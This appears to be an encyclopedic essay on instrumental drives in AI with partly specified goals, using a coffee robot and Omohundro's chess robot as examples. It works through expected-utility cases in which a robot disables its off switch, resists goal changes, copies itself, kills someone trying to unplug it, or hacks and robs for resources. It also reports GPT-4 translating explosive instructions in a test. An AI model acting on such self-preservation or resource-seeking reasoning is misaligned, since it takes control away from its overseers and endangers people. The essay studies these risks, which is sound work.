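# Instrumental drives in goal-directed AI systems whose objectives are only partly specified

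## What it means for an objective to be only partly specified

An instrumental drive is a goal-directed system's standing tendency to pursue something that nobody wrote into its objective because doing so helps achieve that objective. The usual example is staying switched on. Stephen Omohundro wrote two early papers on such drives in artificial intelligence (AI) in 2008, and *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), is one of the leading statements of the idea. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised the underlying worry in 1960, when he warned that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire.

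Wiener assumed in his warning that the machine has a definite purpose and that somebody could check it. Often one of these assumptions is false. Observers may not know the objective, its designers may have left things out, the system may be unsure of it, or the objective may not rank some of the outcomes the system could bring about. The objective is called partly specified in all four cases, but the cases affect instrumental drives differently.

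### The coffee robot

The field's stock example, a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee, comes from *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a Scientific American article by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Fetching coffee is the robot's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Everything else it pursues is an instrumental goal, a means to fetching coffee.

The robot works out the means by planning backwards from its goal. To put a cup on its owner's desk, it must carry the cup from the shop, so it must first get to the shop. Its battery must hold enough charge for the trip there and back. The robot must also keep running throughout the trip, so nobody may switch it off. The instruction doesn't mention the shop, the battery or the switch. Russell argues that the machine has a reason to survive because it can't fetch anything if it is dead, even though neither nature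 nor its designers gave it a survival instinct.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test that separates such means from side effects. An agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. If the beans were certain to be in the machine already, the robot would stay at home instead of getting them, so getting the beans was one of its aims. Its wheels may also scuff the floor, but guaranteeing the scuffs would not make staying at home any more attractive, so the scuffs were not an aim.

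None of this requires a separate component that makes the robot like charging. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* compares assuming such a component to inferring that aeroplane passengers have an inborn urge to buy tickets because they all have one, when they bought them to get somewhere. Bostrom has a similar reservation about the word "drive", because it suggests a felt pull of the kind people experience. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody feels that kind of pull to file one.

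### Utility, expected utility and reward

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In most arguments in this field, the idealised agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

The robot's utility is 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 otherwise. Its battery is low, so it has a 70% chance of completing the trip if it leaves at once and a 95% chance if it charges first. These chances are also the expected utilities, so the robot charges. If there is also a 10% chance that a passer-by will switch it off on the way, its expected utility falls to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Disabling the off switch raises this back to 0.95, so the robot disables it, even though the switch is not in its utility function. If the owner had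 subtracted 0.2 from the utility of every outcome with a disabled switch, disabling it would have had an expected utility of 0.75, and the robot would have left the switch working.

Russell used a starker version in a 2019 exchange, reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The robot's reward comes only from coffee, a human has a small probability of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The optimal solution includes pressing the button. The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that in a world where people retaliate, attacking them is rarely the best way to get coffee. They can both be right, because Russell's result holds for the decision problem as he defined it, and Zador was disputing that the real problem has the same structure. In general, a means must be better than the alternatives,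 not just better than doing nothing. Arbital illustrates this with a $20,000 ticket to San Francisco when another seller charges $400.

A reward function, unlike a utility function, is part of the training set-up. It might give the system one point each time a cup reaches the desk. Training adjusts the system towards behaviour that scored well, but it does not copy the scoring rule into the system, so the resulting goal may differ from the one the designers rewarded. For example, if the coffee shop was at the end of the corridor in every training run, "fetch the coffee" and "go to the end of the corridor" earned the same points, and training could have produced either goal.

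This has happened in CoinRun, a video game that Ward and colleagues use to try out their test. The designers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When experimenters later put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the right-hand end, so by the test it had not been trying to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did learn to go for them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, discusses a similar agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. He doubts that such cases tell us much about more capable systems, since many involve very simple agents, and he expects broad training to narrow the range of errors. The CoinRun result with varied levels fits that expectation, though it does not remove the distinction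 between the rewarded goal and the learned one.

### An aim the agent does not yet have

The robot had no aim concerning its battery when the owner asked for coffee. It might come to act on such an aim in two ways, which require different arguments.

A robot sent to deliver coffee may form the aim of charging its battery while planning the delivery. It works out that the charge will not last, and from then on charging guides what it does. Philosophers disagree about how wanting an end can produce a new want of this kind. The robot has reason to charge only because charging helps it deliver the coffee. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, used this point to reply to Russell in the same 2019 exchange. He argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, its interest in self-preservation disappears and the owner can turn it off. That seems right for a goal that a single delivery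 completes. It is less reassuring if the instruction was to keep the office supplied with coffee, because no delivery completes that goal.

The other possibility is that the aim serves a goal the robot will only acquire or discover later. Suppose the robot has delivered the coffee, and the owner will ask for something tomorrow, but nobody yet knows what. A full battery would help whether the request is for more coffee, the post or a clean floor. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls this "optionality", meaning that an agent reaches and holds states from which it could still achieve a larger set of future goals.

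A robot has a reason to charge tonight for tomorrow's goal only if something it has now connects it to that goal. If today's coffee is its only goal, the usefulness of a full battery tomorrow has no weight in its calculation. The connection is easy to find when the robot will *discover* the later goal. A robot that already aims to do whatever its owner wants, and is waiting to hear what that is, charges to serve a present goal whose details are missing. When the robot will instead *acquire* a new final goal in place of the old one, the connection may be absent. The robot may even have a reason to prevent the change, because, as Bostrom argues, an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future.

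### Four senses of "partly specified"

**Observers do not know the goal.** A visitor who watches the robot roll out of the building does not know its errand, although the robot's objective may be complete and definite. The visitor can still guess that the robot will keep its battery charged, whatever the errand is. Arbital gives a similar example in which explorers find metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet and conclude that the builders wanted to move energy efficiently, for whatever purpose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that a goal can have no explicit statement at all, so that people can only infer it from behaviour.

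A partly specified objective leaves out things that matter. "Fetch coffee" does not mention the price, the queue or the cat asleep in the doorway. A robot given this instruction still has a definite goal, but that goal gives these things no weight. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford researcher on human-robot interaction, gives the example of self-driving cars. People say they want a car that avoids collisions, but very safe cars go too slowly and brake so often that passengers feel sick. Russell compares such omissions to what economists call externalities, the things outside an objective that suffer when somebody optimises it.

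A robot whose objective is only partly specified is unsure what its owner wants, but it might learn by watching. An essay published by Edge describes a domestic robot that learns how desirable coffee is by seeing its owner make some in the morning, while a robot with an English owner learns about tea. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from a person who cannot write her utility function down correctly and a robot that tries to maximise it anyway, so the robot's uncertainty about that function is part of the design.

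**The goal does not rank some outcomes.** The robot's goal might rank neither coffee from the near shop nor tea from the far one above the other. If this is a tie, adding a free biscuit to the coffee makes it better than the tea. If it is a preferential gap, the coffee with a biscuit is better than the coffee alone but still neither better nor worse than the tea. No single utility function can represent a gap, because it would have to give the coffee and the tea the same number. The coffee with a biscuit would have a higher number than the coffee alone, and therefore a higher number than the tea.

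An objective can be partly specified in several of these senses at once, so it is easy to apply a conclusion about one sense to another without noticing. Learning what the errand is would change the visitor's forecast without changing the robot's route. An argument that most goals favour staying switched on therefore supports a forecast about a robot whose goal nobody knows, but it leaves open what a robot with a particular goal will do. Even the forecast has limits. Tarsney (2025) concludes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that without substantive information about an agent's final goals, one cannot always rank its options by how much power they give.

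According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot's uncertainty about what its owner wants changes its conduct only if the robot can learn more. Suppose it puts the probability that its owner wants coffee at 0.6 and tea at 0.4, with utility 1 for the right drink and 0 for the wrong one. If it can't find out more, it brings coffee, just as it would if it were certain that coffee was worth 0.6 and tea 0.4. If it can ask, and the delay reduces utility by 0.1, asking yields 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which is better than the 0.6 it expects from bringing coffee without asking. An owner reaching for the off switch may be giving the same sort of information, and the case for robots that defer to people builds on this possibility.

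That reasoning does not apply to the robot with the incomplete instruction. The robot is certain of its objective, so it has no reason to ask about it and disables the switch to gain 0.095. Asking may not help when the goal has a gap either, because there may be no further fact to learn. Designers' uncertainty about which goal training will produce also does not imply that the trained system will be uncertain and therefore cautious. The CoinRun agent went straight to the right-hand end of the level, even though its designers were wrong about its goal.

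### Goal-directedness as an assumption

So far we have described the robot as having a goal and choosing means to achieve it. This is a modelling choice, as it is when people describe a thermostat as "trying" to keep a room warm. Thorstad notes that many arguments from "power would help with most goals" to "most agents will pursue power" assume artificial agents have goals and optimise them, and that it may not be obvious that they do.

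Ward and colleagues count a system as agent-like to the extent that it adapts when its circumstances change. A related proposal by MacDermott and others holds that a system is directed at a utility function to the extent that its behaviour can be predicted by assuming it optimises that function. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that such measures depend on how the observer has described the goal. Their example is a mouse in a maze, but the same problem arises with the coffee robot, whose single trip to the shop is consistent with the goal of getting this coffee, any coffee, or a hot drink before nine. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness show how well a formal model fits a system, and are not objective. One can accept this and keep the arguments about instrumental drives, but they then apply to a system only to the extent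 that the model fits it.

Researchers have also looked for goals inside language models. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model 253 task descriptions, each listing two to four steps. They read the activity of 122 of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Three tokens before the model began to write the code for a step, a description decoded from those heads matched the coming operation more than 90% of the time. Another language model judged the matches and gave credit for partial ones. Moving the same activity into a program in a different language usually made the model carry out the same operation there. This is evidence that something like a sub-goal can exist in the model before an action and steer it. But the prompt listed every step in advance, so the experiment doesn't show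 whether a model forms aims that, like charging the battery, appear nowhere in its instructions.

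## How wanting an end can produce a new want

The coffee robot starts with one aim, which its owner gave it, and by the time it reaches the charger it is acting on two. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) describes the human counterpart of this step, in which people can settle by reflection what they are to do and the reflection itself moves them to act. Philosophers disagree about how wanting an end leads someone to pursue the means. Some hold that a desire for the end produces a desire for the means, and others that a plan leads the person from one to the other. Two further accounts fit machines more easily because they don't require a mental event. One starts from the purpose that makers give an artefact, and the other from the aims an observer can infer from a system's behaviour.

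### Desire

*Aptness and means-end coherence* (Williams, 2022) starts with a painful massage. Williams did not want the pain for its own sake, but he paid for the massage to improve his posture and health. The massage was intrinsically undesirable but instrumentally desirable.

Williams represents intrinsic desires with a function M, which assigns a number to every complete way the world could turn out. A second function, u, represents instrumental desires. It assigns numbers to propositions such as "the robot charges first" and guides choice. The actual value of a proposition is the M-value of the world that would result if it were true. An instrumental desire is correct when it matches that value, much as a belief is correct when it matches the truth.

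Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the lift is working. With a full battery it can deliver the coffee either way, and with a low one only if the lift works. Delivery is worth 1 and failure 0. Charging first therefore has an actual value of 1 in both cases, while leaving at once is worth 1 if the lift works and 0 if it doesn't. Now take a robot that wants both options equally, to degree 0.5. Williams squares the gap between desire and actual value for each option and adds the results, which gives an error of 0.5 whether or not the lift works. A robot that wants charging to degree 1 and leaving at once to degree 0.5 has an error of only 0.25 in either case. The indifferent robot therefore has a fault that it could find without learning anything about the lift. Williams shows that the only desires free of this fault are those that satisfy

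u(p) = Σ c(if p were true, w would result) × M(w)

for some assignment of probabilities c, where the sum runs over all worlds w. This is expected utility as causal decision theory defines it.

The formula doesn't settle whether the robot wanted to charge before it thought about charging. Since u covers every proposition, perhaps the robot already had a degree of desire for charging, which it would have shown if offered the choice. Or perhaps it had only a desire for coffee and some beliefs about its battery, and formed the desire to charge when it put them together. The first reading fits the notion of a drive better, because a drive is a standing tendency that can exist while the robot isn't reasoning. On either reading, wanting a means is different from the means being useful. If a robot wrongly believes its battery is full, it has no desire to charge, even though charging may have a high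 actual value.

A system might even have an instrumental drive without ever reasoning. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers agents that learn by trial and error and have no model of their surroundings. It uses the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition of intent, under which someone acts with the intention of bringing about X if they want X, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition doesn't require planning. If a robot earned reward for delivering coffee, and delivered more in training when it charged first, it would learn by trial and error to charge more often. It is doubtful that the robot would *believe* that charging leads to coffee, since it has no model of cause and effect.

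When the robot's end leaves something out, its instrumental desires leave it out too. If M, the function that represents the goal, ignores the cat in the doorway, then a strong desire to take the route that goes over the cat can be exactly correct by the robot's own standard. If the goal has a preferential gap, no function M can represent it, and the formula gives no answer.

### Taking the means or dropping the end

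Way observes in *Instrumental Rationality* that someone who decides to give up smoking but takes no steps towards it is irrational. On what philosophers call the narrow reading of the instrumental principle, anyone who has an end ought to take the means to it. The reading is narrow because the "ought" applies only to the means. Way objects that some means are wicked or crazy, and one ought not to take those.

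The wide reading applies the "ought" to the whole combination of attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* uses the example of someone who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow reading he ought to intend the killing, while on the wide reading he ought to either intend the killing, give up the intention to stay in power, or revise his belief that staying in power requires it. Dropping an inconvenient belief seems less rational than dropping an end. Philosophers still disagree about which reading is correct, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* surveys the debate.

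The difference matters for an artificial agent when people would object to the only means available. Suppose somebody is certain to switch the coffee robot off unless it disables the switch. The narrow reading requires the robot to disable it, while the wide reading also allows the robot to give up on the coffee. But the encyclopedia also supposes that the man in its example can change neither his intention nor his belief, so he can comply with the wide requirement only by intending the killing. An agent that maximises a fixed utility function is in much the same position. It can't drop its end, so it can't use the freedom that the wide reading gives people unless its utility function also gives weight to something the means would damage. An agent that can revise an incomplete end has more options.

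Both readings concern means the agent believes are necessary, but most means in this field aren't necessary. For example, the robot had a 70% chance of delivering the coffee without charging. Explaining why it still has a reason to charge requires the weaker idea that charging *promotes* the goal.

### What it takes to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), Sharadin argues that arguments for dangerous convergence rely on the idea of promoting a goal, and that no available account of promotion supports them. He reconstructs Bostrom's argument from two premises. The first is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals. The second is that acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligent agent might have. Together, they imply that almost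 any such agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources. Sharadin accepts the first premise and disputes the second. John Rawls made an argument of the same form before Bostrom, holding that people want certain "primary goods" whatever else they want.

The natural account is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Suppose the baseline is doing nothing. Sharadin imagines a job applicant, Artie, who will get the job only if he does nothing. Doing nothing can't make success more likely than doing nothing does, so on this version it does not promote Artie's goal, even though it guarantees success.

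Other comparisons also fail. Sharadin and Dellsén (2019), in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, discuss Debbie, who gets what she wants by pressing button A but would otherwise have pressed button B with the same result. Compared with not pressing A, pressing it doesn't promote her desire. They also compare the chances before and after an action. Bertie, a conscientious runner, has an 88% chance of training regularly for a marathon, a 10% chance of training sporadically and a 2% chance of not training. His chances of finishing in each case are 95%, 20% and 0.1%, so his overall chance before he begins is about 86%. Sporadic training would lower that to 20%, so by this comparison it works against his goal, even though it gives him a far better chance of finishing than not training.

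Sharadin and Dellsén propose always stating which alternative an action is being compared with. Sporadic training promotes Bertie's goal compared with no training, but not compared with regular training. Sharadin then applies this to resources. Acquiring extreme levels of resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but that is dangerous only where an agent must choose between the two. He compares this to learning that a man called Brett has reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. Acquiring extreme levels rather than moderate ones would be dangerous in many more situations, but there are many goals it does not promote. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop now is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

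The gum example works because extra resources stop helping with some goals, not because of the contrastive account. An agent that maximises expected utility already compares each option with all the others, and it will choose moderate resources whenever they give the same chance of success with fewer drawbacks. So not knowing an agent's goal isn't enough to conclude that it will seek extreme resources, an inference J. Dmitri Gallow has also disputed on formal grounds.

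Sharadin says that his argument can be adjusted for other dangerous behaviour, such as acquiring extreme power or influence. The argument is harder to adjust for staying switched on. Disabling its switch raised the coffee robot's chance of success from 85.5% to 95%. For any machine with a switch, the ordinary alternative to disabling it is leaving it alone, so this dangerous contrast is also a common one. It would apply to a robot sent for gum too. Disabling the switch may not raise the chance of success once people respond, but the contrastive account doesn't include how people respond.

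On the rival account, an action promotes a goal by making the world fit it better. If Sia wants to count all the grains of sand on a beach, a world in which she has counted 99% of them fits her goal better than one in which she has counted 50%, and counting each further grain promotes it. Acquiring resources adds nothing to the count. Sharadin concludes that on this account extreme resources promote a goal only if the goal itself involves them. But the same reasoning rules out ordinary means. Charging a battery doesn't put coffee on the desk, so it would not promote the goal of delivering coffee either. Sharadin acknowledges that defenders of the fit account usually combine fit with probability.

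Sharadin and Dellsén's own account combines fit with probability. They weight the fit of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. An action promotes a goal, relative to an alternative action, if its total is higher. Suppose the degree of fit is the share of the grains on the beach that Sia counts, and that with moderate resources she is sure to count half of them. If she tries to acquire enormous resources, she will count 99% if she succeeds and 10% if she fails. With a 70% chance of success, the expected fit is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.723, which is higher than 0.5, so the attempt promotes her goal. With a 40% chance, it is 0.456, and she does better with moderate resources.

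Sia's case resembles what Sharadin calls open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi. He grants that an agent with such a goal would be frightening if extreme resources do promote it. But he replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended, and that *having* vast resources is different from *pursuing* them, which is difficult and can fail disastrously. The calculation supports the second reply, but it also shows that the reply weakens as the agent becomes more capable, and Bostrom's argument is about superintelligent agents. Sharadin is therefore right that neither account implies dangerous convergence for almost all goals. The probability-based account can still imply it for open-ended goals in very capable agents, and it gives more support to resisting shutdown than he allows.

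An agent may also have a reason to act and not act on it. Thorstad separates the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that agents will pursue power. The second claim is much harder to establish, because agents have several goals and aren't always willing to sacrifice the others for one. Sharadin suspects that such reasons are usually very weak. That is reassuring if an agent has many concerns, but less so if it has a single goal, because it then has nothing to weigh against even a weak reason.

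### Plans that need filling in

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions are more than strong desires. To intend something is to have a partial plan, which creates pressure to fill in the rest. A robot that intends to bring coffee by ten, for example, must still decide which shop to use and when to charge, early enough for the plan to succeed. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists prompting such decisions among the roles that Bratman gave to intentions. Intentions also rule out further intentions that are incompatible with them and lead agents to track whether their attempts are succeeding, but an agent need not intend every side effect it expects.

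On this model, an instrumental drive is the pressure an unfinished plan creates to adopt further steps. The robot aims to charge once it has adopted charging as a step in its plan. Preferring a full battery is not enough, because an intention involves what the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque called "choice with commitment".

Commitment can change what the robot does. A penalty of 0.2 was enough to stop the expected-utility robot from disabling its switch when there was a 10% chance of somebody using it. If that chance rose to 30%, leaving the switch alone would yield 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 and disabling it 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75, so the robot would disable it. A planning robot with a standing intention to leave the switch alone would reject any plan that involved disabling it, without recalculating whenever the odds changed. The protection lasts only as long as the intention,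 and Bratman allowed that agents sometimes have good reason to reconsider.

Designers have used these ideas to build software agents with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, but they have not agreed on a formal definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown, in their textbook on multiagent systems, called the attempt to find one "the road to hell".

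Planners commonly have incomplete ends. A robot can intend to bring a hot drink and choose which one when it reaches the counter. A planner needs to settle on a means only when its plan would otherwise fail, so a robot that has not decided whether to leave the building does not yet need to charge its battery for the trip.

### Deliberating about the end itself

Aurel Kolnai, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson all argued that deliberation often involves specifying ends, as well as choosing them and finding means to them. People hold many of their ends only vaguely, and must work out what achieving them would consist in before they can look for means. Someone who wants to be a good friend to a grieving colleague, for example, mostly needs to work out what being a good friend would involve. Richardson added that a specification should cohere with the person's other ends, so not every specification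 is acceptable. This step is missing from the division sketched in the Brains Blog post *Rational Powers in Action I*, where one theory guides a rational agent in choosing a conception of the good life and another guides its efficient pursuit. The writer of the post finds that sketch too narrow.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines a goal as a desired state of the world or a non-empty set of such states. A vague goal covers a large set with unclear boundaries, and specifying the goal picks out a smaller set.

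Suppose the owner tells the robot to look after a visitor who arrives at ten. The robot takes this to mean bringing her a coffee from the shop. It has a 95% chance of succeeding if it charges first and a 70% chance if it doesn't, so it has a reason to charge. Then it learns that she has driven for three hours and drunk coffee all the way. It now takes looking after her to mean showing her to a quiet room with a glass of water from the kitchen next door. It has a 99% chance of doing that whether or not it charges first, so it no longer has a reason to charge, though it still needs to keep running for the next five minutes.

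The news about the visitor changed what would count as looking after her, which changed the means. If the owner had said that any drink would do, water and coffee would have been two means to the same fixed end. A different specification could also have added means. If looking after her had meant collecting lunch from across town, the robot would have needed more charge than it did for the coffee.

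While the end remains vague, a robot that expects to specify it later may charge its battery just to keep both possible specifications open. Vagueness can thus strengthen a drive that turns out to be pointless once the end is specified. The robot may also choose whichever specification is easiest to satisfy. Richardson's demand for coherence guards against this only if the easiest specification would conflict with the robot's other ends.

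### Ends that makers impose

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, tries to explain instrumental goals without crediting machines with human-like agency. He begins with Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An acorn grows into an oak because the source of that growth is within it. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, but it is for sleeping on because its makers and users gave it that purpose. Fourie treats AI systems as complex artefacts whose ends come from outside, through design, training and deployment.

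Imposing an end makes other things necessary for it, which Aristotle called hypothetical necessity. A house requires bricks and beams in a certain arrangement, although bricks need not become a house. Similarly, if training rewards long-range planning and the system then works where resources are scarce, acquiring resources can become necessary even though no designer specified it. On this account, an instrumental drive is a pattern of behaviour that supplies what the imposed end requires. A system can have such a drive without representing the requirement, because Fourie reads words like "pursue" as descriptions of function.

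Other tendencies arise by accident. A man goes to the market for vegetables and meets a debtor, who repays him. Both had reasons to be there, but neither went to meet the other. Similarly, a training set, a user's request and an infrastructure constraint may together make a system behave as if it had an instrumental goal, although the end imposed on it didn't require one.

Fourie's account also suggests why ends are so often incomplete. Chips serve as material for a model, the model for a commercial service, and the service for an institution. People may impose a different end at each level. These ends may conflict, and the combination may be one that nobody chose.

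He concludes that people should manage instrumental goals as features of such systems, since they can't remove them all as they would a software bug. This involves shaping the ends, the environment and the available actions so that the means stay acceptable. He suggests, among other things, shortening the system's planning horizon, which reduces the need for resources and self-preservation. The account explains well why the horizon matters. A robot that makes a single delivery needs enough battery for one trip, while one that supplies an office all year needs spare parts and continued permission to run. The account also explains how machines can share a tendency without having anything like an urge.

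This account does not predict which tendencies a particular system will have, how strong they will be, or which will give way to other aims. Most useful means aren't strictly necessary, since even the robot has a 70% chance of succeeding without charging, and hypothetical necessity has no degrees. The two categories also cover nearly everything that could happen, because any tendency the imposed end doesn't require can count as an accident. The conclusion about management is more convincing for instrumental goals in general than for any particular one. Bugs also follow from a program's structure, and programmers remove them by changing that structure. Similarly, the robot might no longer need to charge before leaving if the office put a charging point at the coffee shop. Shortening the planning horizon works the same way.

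### Reading aims from behaviour

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. One can use its physics, use its design, or treat it as a rational agent and expect it to act on the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation. He called the last of these the intentional stance. In his view, a system that people can reliably and richly predict in this way has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. By this standard, the robot wants a charged battery if crediting it with that want helps an observer predict where it goes. When the robot's end is incomplete, several descriptions may predict equally well, and Dennett did not think that a hidden fact must decide between them. Rajcic and Søgaard raise a related difficulty about their mouse in the maze, which is that people who agree on what cheese is still have to say what counts as *wanting* it.

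In Ward and colleagues' basic test, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good as the one it chose. With the robot's original numbers, charging first has an expected utility of 0.95 and leaving at once has 0.70. If the battery were certain to be full anyway, leaving at once would also have an expected utility of 0.95, so the robot that charges intends to have a full battery. Similarly, a robot that disables its switch intends to stay on, because if it were certain to stay on anyway, the expected utility of leaving the switch alone would rise from 0.855 to 0.95.

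The test needs refining for agents that act for several reasons at once. Suppose the robot makes one trip for coffee and the post, each worth 1, at a cost of 0.2, so the trip is worth 1.8. If the coffee were certain to arrive anyway, staying at home would be worth only 1, and the same holds for the post. If both were certain, staying at home would be worth 2. The full definition therefore looks for a smallest set of outcomes Y for which some alternative policy π′ satisfies

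E(U under π) ≤ E(U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π),

where U is the agent's utility and π the policy it follows. Every outcome in the set is intended, and the word "smallest" keeps side effects out. The definition applies the same restriction to circumstances, so that an agent doesn't intend what luck would have brought about regardless. It also uses the agent's own beliefs about causes. In a well-known philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian.

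Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if that outcome lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility. An agent whose objective leaves something out can therefore knowingly harm it without intending to. If hurting the cat plays no part in getting the coffee, for example, the robot can foresee the injury and still cause it, and someone who checked the robot for harmful intentions would find none.

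Observers who don't know the goal can use a behavioural version of the definition, in which they make an outcome certain in the real environment and see whether the system changes what it does. The two versions agree if the system maximises expected utility under every such change and switches policy only for a strict gain. A system with preferential gaps needn't satisfy these conditions, because it may keep its policy or switch when neither policy is better.

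Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural version on GPT-4. They instructed it to make a user say "banana" and told it that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 hinted at monkeys first and moved on to bananas once the user had said the word, so getting the user to say "monkey" counts as an intended means. But the prompt had named this precondition and told GPT-4 to reason logically towards its goal, so the demonstration shows GPT-4 acting on a means it was given rather than discovering one.

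Another demonstration by Ward and colleagues shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French into English, but refused the same request when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to give the user this knowledge, since its behaviour changed once the prompt said he already had it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the new prompt named the explosive, or that the name may have led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user had the knowledge.

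### One robot at its charger

At eight in the morning the owner tells the robot to look after visitors that day and says nothing more. Nobody has arrived yet. The robot rolls to its charging bay and stays there until the battery is full.

On the desire model, the robot wants a full battery if it is disposed to choose charging because it expects this to benefit the visitors, even if it hasn't thought the matter through. Bratman's model is stricter, because charging must be a step in a plan the robot has adopted. If the robot later decides that looking after visitors means greeting them at the door beside the bay, it will turn out not to have needed the charge. For Fourie, it is enough that a day's service on a limited battery requires charging at some point, although nothing requires it at eight o'clock. Ward and colleagues would test the robot by fitting a full battery overnight and watching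 whether it still goes to the bay. If it goes straight to the door, it had been visiting the bay for the charge.

Suppose instead that the robot rolls to the charging bay with its battery already full, because the manufacturer programmed it to park there when idle. It has no desire for charge and no plan that includes charging. The manufacturer directly imposed parking as an end, and Dennett's observer could better predict the behavior from the robot's design. On ordinary mornings, when its battery is low, this robot behaves exactly like one that charges so that it can serve visitors.

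## The view that nearly any goal produces the same drives

On the classical view, if the charging robot plans well enough, it will keep its battery charged whether its owner wants coffee, the post or a clean floor. It will also try to stop anyone switching it off, and protect its goal and its supply of resources. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) calls these drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A designer could build a robot that doesn't resist being unplugged, but would have to do so deliberately.

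### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro's main example is a robot that wants only to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his March 2008 presentation, the argument begins with self-improvement. If the robot improves its own software, it plays better in every later game. Suppose it wins 60% of its games and could raise this to 65% by using the time of 50 games to rewrite its search algorithm. With time left for 10,000 games, it would win about 6,470 instead of 6,000. With time left for only 100, it would win about 33 instead of 60. The rewrite increases its total wins only if there is time for more than 650 games.

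Omohundro doubts that designers could prevent a system from improving itself by forbidding it to change its own code. A chess-playing robot with no access to its code could build a second machine to do the improved calculations. But a careless change could damage the robot's goal and spoil all its later play, so he expects the robot to study its own design and write its goal down explicitly before changing itself.

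Omohundro expects the explicit goal to take the form of a utility function. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. Competitors can exploit such preferences, and Omohundro thinks a self-improving machine would remove them even before anyone exploited them. Bostrom is more cautious, arguing that an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, loses little by having incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them. If Omohundro were right, a system with a muddled goal would tend to tidy it up by itself. His example supports this only for circular preferences, not for preferential gaps.

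Once the robot has a utility function, it has a reason to keep it. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines someone trying to make the robot value checkers as well. The robot resists because it would then play less chess. The designers' wording also matters. A robot told to maximise an internal counter of games won could increase the counter without playing, but changing the counter would achieve nothing if the robot had been told to win actual games.

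Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues that an AI would protect itself, much as Russell does with the coffee robot, and says his nine-year-old nephew could follow the reasoning. The robot might also store its data in several places or make copies of itself. If it thought a roboticist would keep trying to unplug it, it would have a reason to kill him, and its utility function gives murder no negative weight.

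The robot would also benefit from computing power and from money for chess books and tutors. Nothing in its goal rules out breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. It does better to acquire these resources early, because it can then use them for longer and get them before anyone else does. Omohundro adds a drive towards efficiency, which leads a system to move resources between its parts until each part would benefit equally from a little more.

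### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom combined a version of this argument with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This skill can serve any goal, so a superintelligent machine could care only about calculating the digits of pi. He compares such a machine to a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan very well.

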